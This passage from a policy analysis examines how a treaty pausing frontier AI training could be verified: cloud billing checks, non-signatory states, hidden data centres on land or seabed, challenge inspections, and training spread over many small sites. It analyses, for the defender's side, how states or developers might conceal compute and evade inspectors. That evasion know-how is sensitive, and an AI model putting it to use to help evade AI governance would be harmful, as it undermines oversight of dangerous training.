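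The billing records alone set a useful limit. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, does 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. Reaching the treaty's cap would take at least

10<sup>24</sup> / (7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 139,000 chip-hours.

A customer that has rented fewer than that from a provider cannot have exceeded the cap there, whatever software it ran. One that has rented more may have exceeded the cap or may only have been answering users' questions, and the provider would need the kinds of evidence that inspectors use at declared sites to tell which. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for classifying workloads were not yet robust against customers who disguise their work.

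Providers may know much less about who the customer really is, because the name on the account may belong to a reseller or a new company whose owners are in another country. Under the new American rule, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are companies from restricted countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Suppliers may also need to learn about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not allow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

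These checks work only if the provider is honest. A provider that belongs to the customer, or depends on it for most of its income, has little reason to look closely. Inspectors would have to compare the provider's customer list with bank payments and network records, and do their own count of its chips.

### Two signatories and a state that stays out

Suppose the United States and China sign a pause, but a third state with 5 per cent of the world's AI compute does not. Based on the mid-2026 stock, that state would have about 1.65 million H100-equivalents. Used together, they could reach the cap in less than half an hour.

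The two signatories could use sellers' records to estimate roughly how many chips the third state had bought. Inspectors could account for declared chips in America and China, but they could not tell whether the third state's chips were still there, what they were running or for whom. They might therefore conclude that no large training run took place on declared chips in China, yet be unable to rule out that a Chinese organisation had carried one out in the third state. China would have the same doubt about American companies.

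Unmonitored data centres in the third state also limit what the signatories can achieve through strict checks at home. If 5 per cent of the world's training capacity is unmonitored, then by the formula used earlier, a 100-fold slowdown at declared sites leaves 6.0 per cent of that capacity available, and a 1,000-fold slowdown leaves 5.1 per cent. The signatories would gain more by bringing the third state's data centres under monitoring than by tightening checks on their own.

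They would still have some access to information if the third state refused to join, because a signatory can question its own companies about what they own or use abroad:

| State that cooperates | What inspectors can obtain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, chip counts and power records | Who is behind the customer's name |
| Where the owner is based | Invoices, customer lists and usage records | Whether the records match what is in the building |
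| Where the user is based | Company accounts and staff interviews | Rentals by a front company or a secret state programme |

Cooperation from owners' home governments could help a great deal, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The United States could require them to report their foreign customers, wherever the data centres are. Company accounts would also help expose large rentals. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $43 million, which a private company would struggle to hide in its accounts. A government could hide that sum more easily.

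If the third state joined the treaty, inspectors could enter its data centres and its police would have a treaty obligation to enforce. At present, Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, as its prime minister stressed in The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. In a separate case, it has charged five people and six companies. Two of the companies had bought 917 servers from a third company, and prosecutors allege that they had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime. These charges may expose diversion, but prosecutors don't have to establish where every chip is now.

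Trade conditions could work even if the host government signs nothing. Chip-making states could sell only to data centres that accept inspections, location checks and reporting on customers. The new American rule already uses access to chips in this way, requiring licences for shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion but exempting American-owned companies that file reports. Under the rule, states that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Such pressure may already have had some effect, since Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

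The threat of withholding chips works best on an owner who wants to expand a data centre. Under a pause, factories might be making few new chips for anyone, so an owner would lose less by refusing inspection. Chips already in the country would also keep working, although their owner might eventually run short of spare parts. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to the states with the weakest oversight, and a non-member could make good money by hosting it.

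### Unwilling buyers and willing parties

The smuggling figures are an uncertain guide to how much computing power would go undeclared under a treaty. China never agreed to the American controls. Selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and American investigators have to reconstruct the trade mostly from outside. A government that had signed a pause would have agreed to register its chips and admit inspectors. It could ban unregistered sales at home and offer owners an amnesty. Many of the chips smuggled into China might then appear on a Chinese register, since their owners would have little reason to hide them from their own government.

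A government that signed a pause agreement and then cheated would be harder to catch than today's smugglers. Grey-market dealers have to find customers, which is how journalists could interview them and count their listings. A state could buy through a few trusted companies, never advertise, and tell its customs service not to look. Epoch AI's assumed detection rates for commercial smuggling would probably be too high for such a programme.

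Investigations can also take longer than a training run. Commerce became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, visited the company in June 2025 and blacklisted it 17 months later, without announcing whether any chips were missing. In those 17 months, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could have completed five runs like the 90-day example. Treaty inspectors would need the right to demand a full count within days, and the parties would have to decide in advance what to do if a company could not account for its chips.

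## A hidden data centre: what satellites, power records and suppliers can reveal

When a count comes up short and nobody can explain the gap, inspectors have to look for the missing chips. They have the best chance of finding them if the chips are all at one large secret site. Suppose a state has put 100,000 H100s in one place, enough to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of such a cluster at about 130 megawatts, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts it at 150 to 200 megawatts, partly because it adds more for networking. The site therefore needs a large power supply, and an equally large cooling system because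 nearly all of that electricity turns into heat.

Nobody has measured how often a search would find a hidden data centre. The data centres on public maps mostly belong to companies that made little effort to hide them, so they are a poor guide to what a government could conceal.

### Building work and cooling equipment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what an analyst can recognise in images with 50-centimetre pixels. A typical site has a substation, rows of backup generators, cooling towers with big round fans, and a very large hall with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse may have the same kind of roof, but it has loading bays where a data centre has cooling equipment.

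Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate the power of a whole site, which typically draws about 1.3 times as much as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. These estimates are rough. For the AI company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts. If a state added a secret 130-megawatt cluster to a declared site of that size, the estimate would be too imprecise to reveal it.

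Satellite images are most useful while a data centre is being built. Projects usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, images from May 2024 showed cleared ground and fenced yards five months before the developer, Khazna, announced a data centre there. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

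Satellite images revealed that exaggeration because the location was public. In May 2024, an analyst with no other information would have seen an ordinary building site. The Federation's own report describes satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown, or to following what happens inside finished ones.

Software could do the first search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. They base their 10-megawatt detection limit on this study alone and assume that nobody has disguised the building.

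Construction is also the only stage at which a hidden data centre is likely to be found before it violates the pause. Finding it seven hours after the operator switches the cluster on may be too late.

### Heat

A running cluster gives off about as much heat as it draws in power. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, can photograph industrial sites by day and night at 3.5-metre resolution, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says the company's images show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu also promises coverage "regardless of weather", although cloud blocks thermal infrared.

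These are a seller's claims about sites whose location is known. Heat shows that something is running, but many factories also give off heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips run constantly. That would rule out some factories, but not those that also work around the clock.

### Electricity on and off the grid

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, day and night. Utility records would show this pattern, and electricity data has been used before to test official claims. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption.

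National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal one site. If a country generates 50 gigawatts and loses 5 per cent of it in power lines, the losses are 19 times the cluster's draw. Analysts need records for individual substations or customers, which are held by utilities in the suspected state. Even with those records, analysts would find many innocent users with a similar pattern of consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts each, with the largest at 500. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night.

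A state can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart think a covert supply of up to the low hundreds of megawatts may be possible, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much electricity. Gas turbines are easier to spot. In April 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 turbines at the Colossus site, where xAI had been offered permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. But the photographers knew where to fly and nobody stopped them, whereas a government can close its airspace. Private power plants may also become less suspicious as more commercial data centres build them.

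### Parts and suppliers

Chips are the most revealing purchase, but a state that already has a hidden stock doesn't need to buy any. It still needs transformers, chillers, generators and network equipment. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 network switches. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 3,600 switches.

Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware and that analysts compare them with customs records. Buyers can split orders among front companies to avoid being flagged. A more basic problem is that large purchases look normal if the buyer also runs declared data centres. An order for 100 chillers would not look suspicious, even if only 80 of them reached the declared site. To notice the other 20, inspectors would have to match suppliers' deliveries with the equipment installed there, much as they would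 for chips. Even then, they would miss anything the state bought before the treaty or made in its own factories.

### On the seabed and underground

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, where water would hide them from satellites better than a roof does. Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and ended the project in 2024. Highlander, a Chinese company, has commercial modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 65 times as much power as the Shanghai site.

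Teague and colleagues found the power supply and cooling manageable. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many interruptions don't need a technician, but somebody has to clean or reseat faulty optical connections by hand, which is extremely difficult on the seabed. Teague and colleagues conclude that the scheme is feasible only for a well-resourced state willing to accept high costs and long delays for secrecy.

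If a state did build it, the running cluster would be hard to find. Cameras can't see 30 metres down, and radar gets almost no return from submerged objects. The warming of the water is roughly

heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of water that mixes).

In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C if summer layering kept the heat in the top 10 metres. A satellite might detect that warming. On most open coasts, currents would carry the heat away fast enough to keep the warming below the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

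Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and an underwater microphone might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so inspectors would need a sonar survey to tell what they had found.

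Construction is much easier to detect because it takes unusual ships and factories. Building the capsules requires skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables this cluster would need. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. Monitors would miss this evidence if the state laid the cable before monitoring began or passed the work off as an ordinary commercial project, but constant repairs would probably keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

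Teague and colleagues think a state would do better to hide the cluster on land than on the seabed. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can reach the hardware, and the builders can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and the presence of staff raises no suspicion. Both may be easier to detect than a seabed site once they are running, but they expect the easier construction to make up for that. They made detailed calculations only for the sea, so this ranking is a judgement.

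Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect tunnelling, though Scher and Thiergart warn that these methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground works. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, but only if they are near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. An underground cluster must also shed heat, so vents or a supply of cooling water might reveal it.

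### Why smaller sites escape

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the physical signs of a data centre fade as the site gets smaller. They round the power draw to about one kilowatt per chip. The last column assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
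| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 to 10 months |

The number of buildings to check grows as the size threshold falls. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures cover data centres of every kind. The estimate for sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low because it misses many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves. Epoch AI's map, which covers only large AI sites, had 75 entries in early August 2026. Epoch AI also warned that many data centres below 100 megawatts could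 together hold a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

So a search for buildings cannot enforce the draft treaty's cap by itself. A site of 1,000 chips looks like part of a hospital from above and reaches the cap in a month. The search is useful against much larger violations, but it becomes less effective even for those as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly gain in computing per watt. At that pace, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years if fitted with new chips.

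Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should rely mainly on tracking chips. They argue that a state that already had 5,000 H100s could probably hide them, because the cluster would draw only about 6 megawatts, and that the state might then link several such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state did try, they think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out.

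### Combining the methods

Inspectors would use several methods at once. If each has its own chance of finding the site (d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and d<sub>3</sub>) and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − d<sub>1</sub>)(1 − d<sub>2</sub>)(1 − d<sub>3</sub>).

Suppose satellites have a 60 per cent chance of finding the cluster, power records 40 per cent and supplier records 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, since no real ones exist. The chance that at least one method finds the cluster is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 88 per cent. Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

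Several detection methods can sometimes miss a data centre for the same reason. If the state finished the building before the treaty began, satellite images show no construction and suppliers have no recent orders to report. If it disguises the cluster as a smelter, the disguise explains the cooling equipment, the heat and the electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which seems too optimistic when the state can choose a cover story that fits both.

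Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the state has found a cover that defeats all three methods. To keep their overall success rates at 60, 40 and 50 per cent, the methods must do better in the remaining cases, at about 86, 57 and 71 per cent. The combined chance of detection is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.14 × 0.43 × 0.29) ≈ 69 per cent.

The chance of missing the cluster has risen from 12 per cent to 31, although no single method has become worse. A fourth method with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the chance of finding the cluster can never exceed 70 per cent. Inspectors would gain more from a method that fails for different reasons, such as interviews with the people who built the site.

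Baker and colleagues note that a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, which would give more outsiders a chance to report it. They still class satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods, because a determined state could get round them.

### False alarms and challenge inspections

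A search sensitive enough to find a disguised data centre will also flag many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 20,000 industrial buildings large enough for the cluster, and one of them contains it. Suppose also that satellite screening has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that building, but flags 1 per cent of the others too. The screening would then produce about 200 false alarms, and each flagged building would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being the right one.

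Suppose power records then confirm 80 per cent of real data centres and clear 95 per cent of the other suspects. About ten buildings that are not data centres would remain under suspicion, and the chance that any remaining suspect is a data centre would rise to about 7 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because a cryptocurrency mine or a large cold store could look like a data centre in both tests for the same reason.

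At 7 per cent, inspectors have good reason to ask questions but no basis for an accusation. Baker and colleagues propose that they first ask for clarification, which might be enough if the owner of a supposed smelter can show shipments of metal. If doubts remain, inspectors could focus interviews, satellite time and technical checks on that site, then ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows.

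The next step is a challenge inspection of the undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues model this on the OPCW's short-notice inspections. They also mention the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force and would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Such a provision would help when analysts have narrowed the search to a district but can't identify the building.

The host will often have secrets unrelated to AI. Under managed access it may cover equipment or close rooms, as long as inspectors can still determine whether the building contains undeclared AI chips. To look for a large cluster, they could follow the power cables and see whether 130 megawatts goes to furnaces or server racks. They could also choose rooms at random. If 20 of 200 rooms contain chips and the host opens any 20 the inspectors pick, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding some.

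Inspectors need to arrive quickly because a host that has been warned may move the chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and satellites could monitor the gates as soon as an inspection was requested. Even if the host emptied the building in time, it would have to explain why the site had so much power and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, which a few lorries could take away overnight.

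An inspection that finds nothing clears only the building inspected, and only for that day. Refusing an inspection raises suspicion, but a state may have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of a weapons plant, and a rival may request a visit mainly to see inside. A quota would limit such abuse. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, which would be enough for all the remaining suspected sites in the example but not for the original 200.

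For a state that keeps refusing, Baker and colleagues list partial penalties and, in extreme cases, a demand that it switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Inspectors could confirm that the declared clusters were off, but the hidden one could keep running.

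## Training spread over many small sites

Small sites are hard to find, but each one trains slowly. A developer could try to train faster by linking many of them to train a single model. This doesn't work with ordinary training methods, because the chips have to exchange far more data than an internet connection can carry. Newer methods exchange much less data, and by 2026 developers had used them to train models with tens of billions of parameters over the internet.

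### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips average their gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home broadband for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and went through about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter and 60 megabits a second, sending one gradient and receiving another takes

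2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The whole run would take 5,000 years.

Chips that share one copy of a model need even faster links. Many large models are now made up of parts called "experts" that sit on different chips, and every layer has to send each token to a few of them and collect the results. Nvidia's GB300 racks give each chip 1.8 terabytes a second for this traffic, compared with 100 gigabytes a second for the lighter traffic between racks. A developer with several sites would therefore rather keep a whole copy of the model at each one and reduce the traffic between copies.

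### Averaging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed one way to do this. All sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each trains its own copy on its own data for a number of steps, H, and site i ends up with parameters θ<sub>i</sub>. The sites then average their changes and apply the result to the shared model:

new θ = θ + α × average of (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ).

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better in the experiments. Every site then downloads the new θ and starts again.

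Eight copies of a model that synchronized once every 500 training steps communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and predicted text slightly better for the same amount of computing. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Later methods also shrink each exchange. One of them, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 parameters, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Compared with 32 bits for every parameter, this makes the update smaller by a factor of

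(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The software stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next update. If sites also wait 30 steps between exchanges, total traffic falls about 4,400-fold.

Compression on this scale weakens the bandwidth limits proposed for declared sites. At 1 megabyte a second, a full DeepSeek-R1 gradient would take more than two weeks to send, but a SparseLoCo update for the same model would take about five hours. Inspectors relying on such a limit would have to lower it or combine it with other checks.

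### What developers have trained this way

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented run of this kind, measured by compute. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system tested participants' updates and rewarded the useful ones. About 17 participants contributed at any one time, and at least 70 over the whole run. The system spent 94.5 per cent of its time computing rather than waiting for data. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

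Parameter counts can be misleading about the scale of these projects. Cruz's *Orion-100B* calls its model the largest run of its kind. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training for cost reasons after only 1.1 billion tokens, so it used roughly 1/700 as much compute. 0G Labs (2026) says it had already trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but its announcement doesn't give the amount of compute, so the model can't be ranked on that measure.

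| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five data centres | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP |

None of these runs exceeded the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though Covenant-72B used almost half that much. Its participants, each with eight B200s, would have had to register their hardware, because the draft requires registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s and eight B200s are equivalent to about 20.

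In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, gives a similar figure. The compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, so at those rates internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, mainly because such projects will struggle to gather enough chips.

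A pause would make the gap matter less. If lawful training stopped, a hidden network would only have to exceed the cap, rather than keep up with advancing frontier models.

Large companies are developing these methods too, mostly because big clusters often break down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips keeps training without waiting for the others, while a central program merges the updates that have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million unreliable chips, eight groups achieved 88 per cent of their potential output, against 58 per cent for ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones. A smaller test mixed two generations of Google chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four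 regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

The Google work implies that a training run can survive the loss of a site, whether a technician or an inspector switched it off, and that a developer evading the pause doesn't need a matching set of new chips.

### What sites below the threshold could do together

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated how much training a developer could do using only sites too small to require registration. The paper tests the 16-chip rule in the draft treaty produced by Rahman's own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would make such a network illegal because it counts the sites as one cluster, but an inspector visiting any one site would find a permitted number of chips.

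The study assumes a well-funded developer with internet links of 100 megabits a second, and inspectors who search for heat, power use and suspicious traffic. It allows the developer about two years for a training run. At today's rate of progress, runs longer than about four and a half months are not worthwhile, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. A pause would slow that progress, making long secret runs more worthwhile.

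Rahman's simulator gives the cheapest hardware that would reach each level:

| Compute after losses from spreading the work | Sites | Cost of hardware | Useful compute after also allowing for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft treaty's cap | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
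| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The top row is the least surprising because, by the draft's arithmetic, even a single cluster at the 16-chip limit could reach the cap in about two years. The second row is more worrying because 34 sites would pass the cap in about two and a half months and then keep training.

Further down the table the network gets much less for its money. Hardware costs rise about 124-fold between the second row and the last, but useful compute only a little more than threefold. Most of the waste comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. Rahman estimates that this loses between 10 and 85 per cent of the work, depending on the network. Long gaps between exchanges cost another 2 to 10 per cent, and compression about 1 per cent. Small sites also have limited memory, which pushes the developer towards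 a model that is too small for the amount of training it gets. (Developers often choose smaller models on purpose because they are cheaper to run, so this last penalty may be overstated.)

The simulator's main loss factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the study extrapolates from these to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman thinks the extrapolations mostly underestimate what a cheat could do, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them predicted. But the study also favors the cheat by assuming an unlimited supply of good training text, sites that all finish each round on time, and two years without being caught. With only six months, a network would need at least four times as many chips to do the same work.

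The estimates in the first two rows look fairly reliable, since they need few copies and modest extrapolation, but the last is closer to an educated guess. Rahman also covers only the initial training of a model, which is the hardest part to spread across sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread because it is mostly inference. The company Prime Intellect used it to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model on more than 800 separate machines. The draft's lower cap on further training of old models, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, may therefore be easier to break with scattered chips than the main cap.

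### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the registration threshold mainly forces anyone cheating to use more sites. A network of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 10 sites if the limit is 1,000 per site, 625 if it is 16, and 1,250 if it is 8.

The extra sites also reduce efficiency slightly. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, each further doubling of the number of copies would require about 14 per cent more compute. A limit of 8 chips would then hinder a cheat without stopping it, and inspectors would have to register ordinary research servers.

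Rahman would rather add a second limit, on memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under a limit on computing power and still hold a large model. The rule would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s have, about 1,280 gigabytes. Training a model of the same quality would then take about five times as many sites, and reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. Someone willing to spend $31 million could probably find $46 million, so the rule would help mainly by increasing the number of sites needed.

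### What inspectors would still have to work with

Satellites and power records won't reveal a 16-chip site, and internet traffic is hardly more useful. Rahman calculates that a network could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using under 40 megabits a second per site, less than the average upload speed of an American household. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, and the sites could vary its timing. Capping everyone's bandwidth would greatly hinder such a network, since at 10 megabits a second the hardware for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost $2.8 billion. But a cap would also severely slow the internet for everyone else, and Rahman rejects it.

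Spreading training over many small sites is less efficient, so it takes more chips, which makes chip tracking more valuable. But the tracking has to follow individual chips. A register of clusters above the threshold would leave out every small site, legitimate or not. Inspectors comparing it with factory records would find many chips missing from the register and couldn't tell from that whether anyone was cheating.

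Even a good chip count would reveal only the larger networks. The 34-site network in the table holds about 540 H100-equivalents, far less than the margin of error in any current estimate of the world's stock. The 4,700-site network holds about 75,000. A careful national count today might not reveal that many, but a list of serial numbers should. Location checks would help with new chips, though manufacturers can't add them to many of the chips already sold.

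People are a better source of evidence against small networks than against single buildings. Somebody has to rent each site, install the machines and fix them. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of coming to the inspectors' attention during the run, through an employee, a landlord or a suspicious invoice. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

for n sites. That gives 2 per cent for two sites, 29 per cent for 34 and more than 99 per cent for 625. The 1 per cent is invented, and a careful operator could keep it lower.

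Sixteen chips in a back room are legal under the draft, so inspectors who found them would still have to show that the chips were working with others at different sites, perhaps from the software, network addresses or payments. Inspectors should also avoid shutting down one site at a time, because that would warn the operators and leave the rest of the network training. Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites.

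### A state with dozens of medium-sized sites

A government has no particular reason to stay below 16 chips per site. If it has already decided to cheat, it can use whatever size is hard to find. Suppose it links 50 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, each with a power draw of about 1 megawatt. At 40 per cent of peak speed, and if spreading the work wastes half of it (roughly what Epoch AI's pattern implies for 50 copies), the network delivers

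50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.

It would pass the draft treaty's cap in about 28 hours. In 90 days it would reach nearly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Nobody has publicly trained a model of that size this way, and the 12-billion-parameter run across four regions was far smaller. Still, the engineering looks easier than it would be for Rahman's small sites, because each location has enough memory for a large model, there are fewer copies to average, and a state can provide fast links between its sites. In Rahman's model, raising the link speed from 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second cuts the hardware cost of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from $31 million to $13 million.

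The links between sites may soon stop attracting attention, because the equipment they use could become standard. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a single 10-gigawatt run spread over many large data centres. Rahman describes its example, in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre join 23 sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are already developing networks to join data centres in different places.

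Any undeclared site of 1,000 chips is a violation in itself, so inspectors don't have to prove that it was part of a network. They would still have to find it, though, and one good cover story could protect all 50 sites. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. No measure gets a high rating against states, but chip registers with location checks, challenge inspections and the memory limit all get a middling one.

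These 50,000 chips are only about 0.15 per cent of the world's mid-2026 stock, so inspectors without the serial numbers would not notice that the chips were missing. They would depend on intelligence agencies and luck.

### Volunteers with home computers

Volunteers with home computers are much less of a threat to a pause. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed hardware that costs about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, so it is not really an example of home computing. A gaming computer can't hold a copy of a large model, so the machines have to share one copy and constantly pass intermediate results to each other, which brings back the need for fast links.

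Developers are also trying to spread training across many separate machines. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an enthusiast's account, reports that in June the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of chips, some of them in gaming machines. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) go further and have each machine train one part of a model separately, but they have done this only on toy problems so far.

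The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, and Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. At that speed, it would in theory pass the draft treaty's cap in five days. Slow links and small memories would make real training on such machines much slower, though perhaps not enough to keep a project of that size below the cap.

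Such a project would be hard to run in secret, however, because the organisers have to recruit strangers, publish software and tell each volunteer's computer where to send its results. Police could go after the organisers and the central servers without having to find the volunteers, although that would be harder if the servers were in a country outside the agreement.

A frontier model would be harder to train this way. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from *AI 2040: Plan A* that it would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. That share will fall as people buy more and faster devices. At current growth rates, the world's consumer computing power would double by the mid-2030s, and the scenario suggests that governments might then have to limit sales or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so they cannot train AI.

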